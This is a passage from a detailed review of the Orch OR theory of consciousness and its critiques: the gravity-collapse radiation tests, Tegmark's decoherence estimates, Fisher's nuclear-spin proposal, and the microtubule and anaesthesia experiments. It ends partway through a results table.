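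"Orchestration" is the organizing of the superposition by the incoming signals and attached proteins. It works only if the tubulins are isolated. If they disturb nearby molecules, those molecules join the superposition and their mass counts towards E_G. The collapse then comes early, with an outcome that depends on the random state of the surroundings. Hameroff and Penrose think that such collapses happen everywhere all the time, and that each one involves a "proto-conscious" experience without information or meaning. (Max Tegmark's calculation that brain superpositions vanish too fast for orchestration, and the replies to it, come later.)

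### What changed between 1996 and 2014

In the 1996 papers, the two states of a tubulin were different shapes of the protein. In Hameroff's 1998 account, one half of the protein could tilt by 30 degrees. Laura McKemmish and colleagues objected that tubulins switching shape in step would use too much energy and produce too much heat. The 2014 version therefore drops the large shape changes. Its two states are opposite orientations of electric or magnetic dipoles in ring-shaped parts of the protein, and the nuclei move only a few femtometres. Hameroff and Penrose concede that their earlier illustrations were "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading".

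The earlier theory also needed a gel of the protein actin, which would set around the microtubules and dissolve again about 40 times a second. The gel would insulate the microtubules while they computed, and they could communicate with the rest of the cell when it dissolved. By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose thought the gel might be unnecessary, because they took newer experiments as evidence of quantum coherence in warm microtubules. Hameroff had published twenty testable predictions in 1998. In their 2014 review, he and Penrose treated the three about the gel as moot, and judged that about six of the others had some support and the rest were unclear or untested.

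The biggest change was to how long each superposition must last. Keeping billions of tubulins in superposition for 25 milliseconds would be very hard, so in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose suggested that the brain's rhythm might be a beat. Two musical notes of almost the same pitch produce a slow throb at the difference between their frequencies. In the same way, a superposition of states that oscillate 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 times a second would beat 40 times a second. Each superposition might then have to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds.

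That collapse is 2.5 million times faster, so it needs 2.5 million times as many tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that this would take about a billion neurons, or 1% of the brain. At their earlier estimate of a million tubulins per neuron, it would take half the brain. One beat also lasts long enough for millions of collapses, which weakens the connection between a collapse and a conscious moment. Hameroff and Penrose call the idea tentative and keep the older scheme alongside it.

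### Superposed minds and conscious machines

Hameroff gives the example of glimpsing a familiar woman who might be Amy, Betty or Carol. For 25 milliseconds, your tubulins are in a superposition of all three answers, and this processing is preconscious. Then they collapse and you see that she is Carol. You never have an experience of recognizing all three at once, so a superposed mind has no experience with contradictory contents. (Hartmut Neven and colleagues have proposed the reverse, that the conscious moment comes when a superposition forms.)

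Orch OR also implies that no conscious moment has occurred in a computation that can still be reversed, because conscious moments require collapse and collapse is irreversible. Deutsch's observer would therefore have had no experience to report in the note.

Aaronson denies that a mind on an error-corrected quantum computer would have experience, because no records leak out. Penrose and Hameroff's theory, Orch OR, also implies that the machine would have no experience, but because its qubits put hardly any mass in two places. Gravity would take far too long to collapse them, so decoherence or the operators' measurements would end the superposition first. Leaking records would not help under Orch OR, since a leak would ruin the orchestration.

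An ordinary computer doesn't keep its bits in superposition. Collapses happen inside it, as they do in a stone, but they play no organized part in the program. On this theory, it could have at most scattered proto-conscious events, even if it talked convincingly about having feelings.

Penrose and Hameroff don't restrict consciousness to living things. In 1998 Hameroff estimated that an artificial device would need nanograms of matter in superposition to collapse in a useful time, far more than the ions, electrons or nuclei in quantum computers. He thought building such a device would be very difficult but possible, and suggested that devices of this kind "may hold the only promise for conscious computers". In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose also speculated that creatures living on neutron stars, as in two novels by Robert Forward, would have conscious moments about a million times as often as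 we do. They suggest that experience is more intense when more mass is in superposition. If so, a large enough device could have faster and more intense experiences than any brain, though each would still have a single, definite content.

### The underground test at Gran Sasso

Penrose's formula gives the average time before a collapse but doesn't describe how the collapse happens. Diósi wrote a full equation in which collapse acts like a faint noise that constantly jostles every particle. Electric charges radiate when jostled, so all matter should emit a little radiation even if none of it is in a large superposition. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation.

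The predicted amount of radiation depends on a length R₀, the size of the region over which each particle's mass is spread. Without any spread, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation, with the radiation proportional to 1/R₀³. Diósi treats R₀ as an unknown constant that experiments have to limit. Penrose instead takes it from the quantum spread in the position of each nucleus, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a cold germanium crystal.

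The detector was a germanium crystal 8 cm wide and 8 cm long, surrounded by layers of copper and lead. It was in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under 1,400 metres of rock, which reduces cosmic rays by a factor of almost a million. Over about 62 days, the team recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with 506 in a simulation of the known radioactive sources. According to Diósi's equation, collapse should have added 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ events, with R₀ in metres, or about 144,000 for Penrose's value of R₀. Even if collapse caused all 70 events above the simulated total, that is about 2,000 times too few. The team concluded, with 95% probability, that R₀ is more than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

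Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues (2022), in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation*, worked out what the Gran Sasso limit on R₀ implies for Orch OR. If a nucleus is spread over R₀ and moves by a much smaller distance d, it still overlaps almost completely with its displaced copy, so its self-energy drops from about Gm²/d to about Gm²d²/R₀³. With d at 2.5 femtometres and R₀ at the limit, the energy is about ten trillion times smaller, and a collapse in 25 milliseconds requires around 4 × 10²³ tubulins. The entire brain has only about 10²⁰, according to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022).

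If whole tubulins were instead in two places about 3 nanometres apart, 10¹² of them would be enough. But the brain would have to keep them in superposition for 25 milliseconds, far beyond anything physicists have achieved, and the theory would again need the kind of large movements that Penrose and Hameroff dropped from it in 2014. Derakhshani and colleagues call Orch OR, when based on the simplest collapse model, "highly implausible in all the cases analyzed".

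The tubulin count is doubtful even without the radiation test. Hameroff and Penrose's figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ treats each nucleus as if its position were sharp to within 2.5 femtometres. Under Penrose's own rule, a nucleus in cold germanium spreads over a distance 2,000 times as large. If the nuclei in tubulin are equally spread out, the same estimate gives roughly 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, which is more than a brain contains. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge "a large uncertainty" about this spread, and whether the theory is possible depends on its size.

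### Replies and later results

McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, agrees that the experiment refutes one version of Orch OR but objects that nobody ever held it. Penrose thinks collapse is instantaneous, not gradual and noisy as in Diósi's model. He also thinks it acts backwards in time, so that once a particle collapses, it has always been close to where it ended up. On this view, the particle never receives a sudden kick that would make it radiate.

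This reply avoids the Gran Sasso result, but Penrose has no exact equations for retroactive collapse, which Derakhshani and colleagues count as a weakness. McQueen answers that the exact models rely on existing concepts, which have led to unwanted radiation and tension with relativity, so it is reasonable to wait for better ones. That is a fair reason to keep looking, but without exact equations experimenters have little to test apart from the lifetime formula. If retroactive collapse means that the tubulins were never really in two places, it is also unclear how their superposition could have done any computing, as Orch OR requires.

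An equation for Penrose's kind of collapse would probably need to be very different from the existing ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Experiments Spell Doom for Decades-Old Explanation of Quantum Weirdness*, Donadi and Angelo Bassi have shown that any model of dynamical spontaneous collapse should predict radiation.

Two later searches tightened the limit on Diósi's version, and *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) converts their results to a common scale. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, raised the minimum R₀ to about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, including a later correction. In 2026 XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, raised it to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, more than eight times the Gran Sasso limit. The maximum radiation from this kind of collapse is therefore almost 600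 times weaker than Gran Sasso alone allowed.

Curceanu and Diósi both worked on the 2021 experiment, whose team concluded that Penrose's proposal, "in the present formulation, is ruled out". In their 2026 paper, they conclude more narrowly that the searches exclude Penrose's value of R₀ only in combination with Diósi's equation, and that the lifetime formula by itself "was not tested at all". Noise that is weaker at high frequencies could also cause collapse with less radiation, but Curceanu and colleagues add that anyone who proposes such noise must specify it and check it against other experiments.

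A direct test would put a heavy enough object in two places at once and measure how long the superposition lasts. In 2003 Penrose and three other physicists proposed using a mirror weighing about a nanogram, similar to the mass of tubulin that Orch OR requires for one conscious moment. By Penrose's formula, the mirror's superposition should collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Donadi and colleagues explain that experiments were still far from this. Physicists had put rubidium atoms in superpositions half a metre wide, but single atoms are far too light. They had also put vibrations of about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms in diamond into a superposition, but it lasted only about a trillionth of a second.

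Curceanu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that a direct test will not be possible until laboratory techniques improve. If a mirror stayed in superposition for much longer than the formula allows, Orch OR would lose the mechanism it depends on. If the mirror collapsed in the predicted time, Penrose would be right about gravity, but the experiment would provide no evidence that a collapse involves any experience.

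## Tegmark's calculation that brain superpositions vanish too fast, and the replies

Orch OR works only if the tubulins in a person's neurons stay in superposition until gravity collapses them. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how long superpositions could last in the brain's warm, wet interior. He estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would decohere in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and that a superposition of an electrical disturbance in two places along a microtubule would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take far longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second, so he concluded that the brain thinks as a classical system.

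### Why a million displaced ions are so fragile

A resting neuron is about 0.07 volts more negative inside than outside. When it fires, channels in its membrane open and sodium ions rush in until the inside is about 0.03 volts more positive. The membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, so the number of ions that cross is

N = Aε₀ΔU/(qh)

where A is the area of bare membrane, ε₀ is the electric constant, ΔU is the change in voltage, q is the charge of one ion and h is the membrane's thickness. Tegmark takes an axon, the neuron's output fibre, that is 10 cm long and 10 micrometres wide. Insulation covers all but a thousandth of its surface, and the membrane is 8 nanometres thick. This gives about 2 million ions, which he rounds to a million. A neuron that is both firing and not firing therefore has a million ions both inside and outside the membrane, about 10 nanometres apart.

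Water molecules hit these ions constantly, and a single hit gives away where an ion is. At body temperature a water molecule has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, so the way it bounces depends on the ion's position to roughly that precision. To find how often one ion is hit, multiply the density of water molecules by the ion's effective target area and the typical speed:

(3 × 10²⁸ per m³) × (2 × 10⁻¹⁸ m²) × (330 m/s) ≈ 2 × 10¹³ hits per second

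One ion on its own would stay in superposition for about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. But the million ions share one superposition, with all of them inside the membrane in one part and all of them outside in the other. A molecule that has hit any of them therefore carries a record of whether the neuron fired, like the copied qubit that ruined the interference test. Together the ions take 2 × 10¹⁹ hits per second, so the first arrives after about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark, who works only to rough powers of ten, gives 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

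| Superposition | Disturbance | Time to decohere |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with other ions | 10⁻²⁰ s |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with water molecules | 10⁻²⁰ s |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Electric forces from nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ s |
| Microtubule disturbance in two places | Electric force from the nearest ion | 10⁻¹³ s |

Changing the details of the neuron doesn't help much. If only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and even the fastest neurons take ten billion times as long to fire.

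Tegmark suspects that people who expect parts of the brain to be well isolated have confused decoherence with friction. A grain drifting through water slows only after many collisions, because each molecule takes away a tiny share of its momentum, but a single molecule takes away nearly all the information about where the grain is.

### The microtubule estimate

For microtubules, Tegmark used a model in which a kink, a place where the tubulins' electrical polarity reverses, travels along the tube. The kink has about a thousand times the charge of an electron. Some supporters of quantum microtubules argue that the water nearby is ordered and belongs to the quantum system, so he ignored collisions with water and counted only the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid. The kink pushes this ion differently depending on where the kink is. Once the difference in the ion's momentum exceeds its own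 quantum uncertainty in momentum, the ion holds a record of the kink's position. This takes a time

τ ≈ a³√(mkT)/(Ngq²s)

Here a is the distance to the ion (26 nanometres), m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of electron charges in the kink, g is the constant in Coulomb's law, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. Tegmark takes s to be at least the width of the microtubule, 24 nanometres. The formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which he states as 10⁻¹³. The kink needs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, so its superposition would vanish long before it had moved any significant distance.

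Tegmark adds that no undiscovered quantum process could make consciousness quantum if different experiences correspond to different patterns of neural firing. To affect experience, the process would have to communicate with neurons, which decohere constantly, so it would decohere too. This argument seems weaker than his calculation, because an isolated process could finish its work first and pass on only the result, as a quantum computer does when its operators read out the answer.

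Tegmark accepts that brains enter superpositions. He imagines somebody who counts to three and makes a snap decision to smile or frown. If the outcome depends on a quantum event in the brain, the brain evolves towards both decisions, but decoherence separates them while the superposition is still forming. Each branch then contains a person who made one decision. According to Tegmark, we are "never even close" to perceiving a superposition of different perceptions. This doesn't refute Chalmers and McQueen's theory, because both branches remain in the equations after decoherence and consciousness could still collapse them to one.

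### The reply by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002. They agreed that a neuron is unlikely to stay in a superposition of firing and not firing, but said that Orch OR doesn't need it to. They disputed Tegmark's microtubule estimate because Orch OR proposes that each tubulin is in a superposition of two states, with its atomic nuclei displaced by femtometres, rather than that a kink is in two places at once.

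| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A travelling kink | The state of a tubulin |
| Distance between the two positions | 24 nanometres | A few femtometres |
| Source of the electric force | A charge of about 1,000 electrons | A tubulin's dipole |
| Distance to the nearest ion | 26 nanometres | 14 nanometres |
| Weakening of the force by the surrounding fluid | None | Tenfold |
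| Time to decohere | 10⁻¹³ s | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |

They replaced the charge with a dipole, which has a positive and a negative end, because ions in the fluid gather around tubulin's charges and cancel their field beyond about a nanometre. But most of the increase in the superposition's lifetime comes from using a smaller distance between the two superposed positions. *Quantum Models of Mind* uses tubulin's dipole with a separation like Tegmark's and gets a lifetime of only 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

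The femtometre distance in Hagan and colleagues' calculation is doubtful. In the version of Orch OR they were defending, tubulin changes shape, and its mass moves by about a tenth of the radius of one of its halves, or roughly a fifth of a nanometre. That is nearly 100,000 times the distance they used. An ion outside tubulin responds to the electric field, so the relevant distance is how far tubulin's charges move. With a fifth of a nanometre, their formula gives a decoherence time of about a nanosecond instead of 10⁻⁴ seconds. The 2014 version of Orch OR has no large shape changes, but reversing a dipole also changes the field outside, even if the nuclei barely move.

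Their formula also contains the dipole of only one tubulin, whereas a conscious moment is supposed to require about 2 × 10¹⁰ of them. In Tegmark's equations, a nearby ion reduces interference by a factor e^(−t²/2τ²) after time t. If n tubulins disturb separate ions, the factors multiply to e^(−nt²/2τ²), so the survival time shrinks by √n. For 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, it shrinks by a factor of about 140,000, from 10⁻⁴ seconds to less than a nanosecond. Orch OR requires 25 milliseconds, about 35 million times as long. The 2014 proposal that each superposition need last only 10⁻⁸ seconds narrows the gap, but it requires 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, so by the same reasoning the survival time is still too short by a factor of about 20,000.

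Hagan and colleagues rely on shielding to get close to 25 milliseconds even for one tubulin. They suggest that the cell's energy supply could maintain the layers of ordered water that cling to microtubules faster than the surroundings disrupt them, much as a steady energy supply keeps a laser coherent at room temperature. They estimate that superpositions could last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if the actin gel from the early version of Orch OR also enclosed a bundle of microtubules, because the nearest disturbing ion might then be hundreds of nanometres away. The gel would also answer Tegmark's argument about contact with neurons, because it was meant to dissolve after each computation.

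The comparison with lasers doesn't carry over well, because pumping energy into a laser keeps many photons in step but doesn't preserve a superposition of two different patterns. Quantum error correction could preserve one, and Hagan and colleagues suggest that helical paths around the microtubule might hold the error-correcting code, but they don't identify anything in the cell that would detect and repair errors. If the gel is unnecessary, as Hameroff and Penrose thought by 2014, the longest survival times that Hagan and colleagues calculated no longer apply.

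Another of their objections is that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decohere faster as the temperature falls, contrary to all experience with quantum devices. This follows from its √(mkT) term. A warm ion has a more uncertain momentum, so a small push takes longer to change the momentum by more than that uncertainty. Tegmark had assumed that the ion's position was as precisely defined as the uncertainty in its thermal momentum allowed, which makes the survival time as long as possible. The formula therefore can't be a general law of decoherence, but this gives no reason to think that superpositions at 37 °C last longer than he estimated.

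### The critiques of 2009

Other critics doubted that tubulin could behave as Orch OR requires even if decoherence weren't a problem. Adams and Petruccione (2019), in *Quantum effects in the brain*, summarize two such critiques from 2009. In one, McKemmish and colleagues objected to the shape changes and argued that the electrons in a single ring-shaped part of tubulin can't form the necessary superposition, because they already spread over the whole ring. Hameroff and Penrose now use the electron clouds of two or more rings instead.

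The other critique, by Reimers and colleagues, concerns Fröhlich condensation, in which a supply of energy makes many vibrating molecules settle into one shared vibration. They argued that Orch OR needs a strong, coherent form of this, and that a weak, classical form was enough to explain the megahertz vibrations reported in microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose answered with later reports of resonances in single microtubules at kilohertz, megahertz and gigahertz frequencies. But classical objects such as bells also resonate, so resonance alone isn't evidence of a quantum superposition.

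Critics have also objected that Orch OR favours one arrangement of tubulins, the A lattice, while mouse brains contain mostly the B lattice. Its defenders reply that only some microtubules need the right geometry.

Adams and Petruccione think the decoherence objection has weakened somewhat, since there is evidence that quantum effects assist photosynthesis. This evidence is a reason not to dismiss quantum effects in living things altogether. But photosynthesis passes energy between neighbouring molecules in trillionths of a second, so it doesn't show that a cell could keep billions of proteins in superposition for milliseconds.

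### Fisher's nuclear spins

A better way around Tegmark's calculation is to store quantum information where colliding ions and water molecules can't easily disturb it. In *Quantum Cognition*, the physicist Matthew Fisher (2015) proposed using the spins of atomic nuclei, which behave like tiny magnets. A nucleus can have its spin in two directions at once without any charge being in two places.

Many nuclei respond to electric fields through their shape, but those with the smallest nonzero spin, ½, respond only to magnetic fields. Among the common elements and ions in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have such nuclei, and Fisher chose phosphorus. Cells carry it in phosphate ions, where its spin stays coherent for only about a second because an attached hydrogen nucleus disturbs it. He therefore proposed that the phosphates enter Posner clusters, which contain nine calcium ions and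 six phosphates. Nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they don't disturb the phosphorus.

Fisher estimated how long the spins would last. Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water would make a phosphorus spin turn about 10³ times a second, which alone would scramble it within milliseconds. But the cluster tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so the disturbances mostly average out, and the coherence time becomes

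10¹¹/(10³)² = 10⁵ seconds

or about a day.

Fisher also proposes how the spins could affect neurons. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, which is two joined phosphates. Fisher argues that the reaction strongly favours pairs whose phosphorus spins are in the entangled state (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2. The separated phosphates can end up in different clusters, and the clusters in different neurons. Two clusters can bind only if a combined property of their spins adds up to zero. Bound clusters dissolve more easily and release 18 calcium ions, which prompt the neuron to release more of the signalling chemical glutamate. Binding in one neuron would therefore be correlated with binding in another, and the firing of the neurons that receive the glutamate would be correlated too.

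Decoherence at the moment of binding doesn't undermine Fisher's proposal, because binding is the measurement that reads out the spins. Fisher uses "quantum cognition" to mean only that nuclear spins affect how neurons signal. Even if he is right, this wouldn't show that a person ever has a superposed experience.

### From 21 days to less than a second

Fisher and his colleagues later raised the estimated lifetime to 21 days. Player and Hore, in *Posner qubits*, pointed out that the phosphorus nuclei within a cluster disturb one another, which limits the entanglement between two clusters to 37 minutes. They expected the real lifetime to be much lower, because thicker fluid would slow the tumbling, dissolved oxygen is magnetic, and clusters might swap phosphates with their surroundings.

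They also found that entanglement spreads within a cluster even without any effect from the surroundings, because each entangled spin interacts with the other five. Within a second, the chance of finding the original pair in its entangled state falls to 25%, the same as for two random spins. It rises only occasionally above the 50% needed for the pair to count as entangled.

Posner clusters may also lack the symmetrical shape that Fisher assumed. In *The Biological Qubit*, Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022) simulated 102 possible structures and found that in 95% of them the pair lost its entanglement in less than a second. A cluster drifts only about 45 micrometres in that time, and would take about 14 hours to travel a centimetre. This makes the proposed link between distant neurons very implausible.

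In the simulations, smaller clusters, with four phosphates instead of six, stayed entangled much longer, for hundreds of seconds or more. The spins in a pair of asymmetrical four-phosphate clusters can oscillate at up to 7,380 different frequencies, compared with about 2 million for a pair of asymmetrical Posner clusters, so the oscillations are less likely to cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody appears to have observed these smaller clusters in an experiment.

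All these results depend on how strongly the phosphorus spins interact, which researchers have calculated but not measured for Posner clusters. Adams, Sinayskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Entanglement and coherence in pure and doped Posner molecules*, found that very little entanglement remains at the calculated strengths. More would remain if the interactions were stronger. They are about a hundred times as strong in ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells.

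The first step of Fisher's proposal is also in doubt. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) reports that splitting pyrophosphate is an inefficient way to create entangled spins in realistic models. It adds that nobody has shown how the spins would affect a neuron's signals.

### Experiments with lithium and calcium

Fisher suggested testing his idea with isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different nuclei. Lithium-6 and lithium-7 are chemically almost identical but have different nuclear spins. If lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder, enters Posner clusters, the two isotopes should disturb the phosphorus spins differently. Fisher cites a 1986 experiment in which mother rats on lithium-6 were unusually alert and those on lithium-7 were unusually dull, and he called for a replication. In *Are we quantum computers, or merely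 clever robots?* (2017), he argues that the difference in mass is unlikely to explain the result, because water surrounds each ion in the body with a much heavier shell.

Laboratory results give Fisher some support. In *Evidence for a possible quantum effect* (2025), Straub, Patel and colleagues, including Fisher, found that the two lithium isotopes have different effects on how calcium phosphate forms in solution. *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* describes a similar difference in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy. It attributes the difference to nuclear spin, mainly by ruling out other explanations. According to *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, mitochondria don't take up more of one isotope than the other, so unequal uptake doesn't seem to explain the difference.

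If spin is the cause, these experiments show that nuclear spins can influence how calcium phosphate forms, but not that the phosphorus spins are entangled, let alone that entanglement connects neurons.

Calcium provides another test. Calcium-43 has a large nuclear spin, while ordinary calcium-40 has none, so calcium-43 should disrupt the phosphorus spins in any cluster that contains it. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that the two isotopes had the same effect on anaesthesia in mice. This counts against Fisher's proposal, though only to the extent that calcium-43 reached the clusters. (Neven and colleagues appeal to a similar difference between isotopes of the anaesthetic xenon, which comes up later.)

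### Superpositions the calculation doesn't cover

Tegmark's numbers apply to superpositions of electric charges in different places, in warm tissue with no error correction. They make it very unlikely that neurons stay in a superposition of firing and not firing long enough to matter. They don't rule out brief quantum effects in the brain's chemistry, and they don't apply to nuclear spins, which face the separate problems described above.

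The calculation also doesn't apply to a mind on an error-corrected quantum computer. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) calls decoherence the key challenge in building a full-scale quantum computer and the weakest point in the case for a quantum brain. In a computer, though, engineers can suppress decoherence with error correction. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) describes how Posner clusters could in principle detect some errors in their spins, but nobody has shown that cells do this.

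Tegmark's reasoning could still apply inside such a machine. If it simulated a brain down to the ions and water molecules, the simulated water would record whether each simulated neuron had fired, as quickly in simulated time as real water does. The simulated person's mental states would therefore separate into branches, as he thinks ours do. But every record would still be inside the machine, so the operators could run the simulation backwards and recombine the branches, which would put the simulated person in the position of Wigner's friend.

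## Experiments on microtubules and anaesthesia

Tegmark and his critics argued mostly over calculations. Several laboratories have since run experiments on microtubules, and defenders of Orch OR cite the results as evidence for the theory. To support it, experiments would have to show that microtubules have a quantum effect of the right kind, that the effect lasts long enough to be useful, that it changes what neurons do, and that consciousness depends on it. Most of the experiments address only one of these claims.

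### Energy passing between tryptophans

Tryptophan is an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and then glows faintly. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans, and an excited one can pass its energy to a neighbouring molecule, as chlorophyll does in photosynthesis. Kalra, Benny and colleagues measured how far the energy travels in microtubules assembled from pig-brain tubulin (*Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, 2023). Hameroff and Penrose were among the co-authors.

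Kalra and colleagues attached a dye to some of the tubulins. The dye takes energy from excited tryptophans, so their glow fades sooner. The further the energy can travel, the more a given amount of dye shortens the glow, because the energy reaches a dye molecule more easily. This shortening was about three times as strong in microtubules as in loose tubulin. They calculated that the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres in a microtubule and 4 nanometres in loose tubulin. The standard theory, in which energy hops at random between molecules, predicted only about 1.5 nanometres.

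They then added an anaesthetic, either etomidate or isoflurane, and the distance fell to 5.6 or 5.8 nanometres. Neither drug changed the glow of the dye or of loose tubulin, so the drugs weren't simply interfering with the measurement.

Ma and Wang think a coherent quantum process explains the long distance more naturally than hopping does. But Kalra and colleagues describe their results as consistent with energy moving in several hops. They suggest that the standard theory may fail because some of the molecules are so close that their electron clouds overlap, which would make each hop easier. That explanation doesn't require a superposition spread over many tubulins.

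The experiment also provides little evidence that a superposition lasts long enough. Ma and Wang treat microtubule experiments of this kind as showing a quantum state that persists for about 10⁻⁸ seconds. However, energy can stay in one molecule or hop at random between molecules for that long without a lasting superposition. The energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs billions of tubulins to act together.

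Kalra and colleagues suggest that the anaesthetics change how tubulin screens the electric forces between molecules. In simulations, both drugs bound weakly to 16 places on the protein, without a preferred site. Kalra and colleagues also mention, without giving the data, that picrotoxin weakened the dye's effect too. Picrotoxin causes convulsions, so this is some evidence against the idea that reducing energy transfer makes people unconscious. They think it unlikely that living things use the effect.

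### Ultraviolet superradiance

Superradiance is more clearly a quantum effect. Suppose that N molecules share one excitation equally, so that each has it with amplitude 1/√N. If the molecules are much closer together than the wavelength of the light, their contributions to emitting it add up to

N × 1/√N = √N

The rate of emission depends on the square of this, so the group emits light N times as fast as one molecule would.

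Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, simulated superradiance in structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans. In a perfectly regular centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps cells divide, the fastest state emitted light about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan. When they added random energy differences between the tryptophans, comparable to the thermal energy at room temperature, the rate fell to about 20 times that of a single tryptophan.

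They couldn't test the large structures in the laboratory, partly because these scatter too much light. Instead they measured the quantum yield, the percentage of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits, for three smaller ones:

| Sample | Yield with 280 nm light | Yield with 295 nm light |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan alone | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

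Superradiance predicts the rise in yield from tubulin to microtubules, but slower energy losses could also explain it. The yield depends on how quickly the tryptophans emit light compared with how quickly they lose energy in other ways. With 280 nm light, the rise could mean that microtubules emit light 1.8 times as fast as tubulin, or that their other losses are 44% slower. Babcock and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely, because putting tryptophan into tubulin seems to increase the losses. They urge caution, however, because they didn't time the emission, which would be needed to settle the question.

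Babcock and colleagues also calculate that some states emit light so slowly that they would last for tens of seconds if they lost energy in no other way. Because of that condition, the figure is only weak support for a theory that needs long-lived quantum states. A lone tryptophan loses about seven times as much energy in other ways as it emits as light, and it does so within nanoseconds.

So the measurements are good but provisional evidence that a quantum effect exists in microtubules at room temperature. But this effect, in which many molecules share the energy of a single photon, is very different from Orch OR's superposition of displaced atomic nuclei. It is also unclear where the ultraviolet light would come from in the brain. Cells emit a little light as a by-product of metabolism, and Babcock and colleagues raise the "tantalizing possibility" that axons could guide such light between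 distant groups of tryptophans, but they describe the connection between this faint light and tryptophan networks as far from clear.

Wiest and others link superradiance to anaesthesia, but Kalra and colleagues' anaesthetic experiment measured how energy moves, not superradiance. The obvious experiment is to repeat Babcock and colleagues' measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon, time the emission, and see whether superradiance returns when the drug is washed out. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) still lists this as future work.

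### Rats that stayed awake longer

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules. A drug that stabilizes microtubules might therefore make an animal harder to anaesthetize. Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers put each of eight male rats in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long the rat took to lose its righting reflex. A rat has lost this reflex if it can't get back on its feet within 30 seconds of being turned on its back, and researchers commonly treat the loss as the moment the rat becomes unconscious. After three to six sessions, they gave the rat a dose of epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilizes microtubules and reaches the brain. They continued the sessions for up to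 22 days. Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose the reflex after the drug, and the average delay was 69 seconds. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

The study's main weakness is that every session with the drug came after every session without it. Rats can build up a tolerance to isoflurane, and no comparison group received only the dummy injections on the same schedule. Khan and colleagues estimated from pairs of sessions two days apart that tolerance could add 2.5 seconds a day to the delay. That makes 40 seconds over 16 days, which is too little to explain the whole 69-second delay.

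Other numbers in the paper make this less reassuring. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, over about 70 days. When the team resumed these rats' sessions after a 41-day break, the rats slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the treated rats. Repeating the calculation with this rate gives 72 seconds, enough to explain the whole effect. When the team left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the delay shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds, which includes the 40 seconds they attributed to tolerance.

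The drug may well have had an effect. The treated rats had shown no sign of growing tolerance before they received it, and in the untreated rats, sessions exactly two days apart tended to get shorter. But an experiment with eight rats and no parallel control group can't show how large the effect was.

Li, You, Martyn and colleagues (2025) used parallel control groups in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*. They treated mice for at least two weeks and measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the mice lost the righting reflex.

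| Drug | Treated mice | Control mice | Treated animals became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | 0.75% | 0.97% | Easier to anaesthetize |
| Paclitaxel | 1.05% | 0.98% | Slightly harder to anaesthetize |
| Morphine | 1.16% | 0.97% | Harder to anaesthetize |

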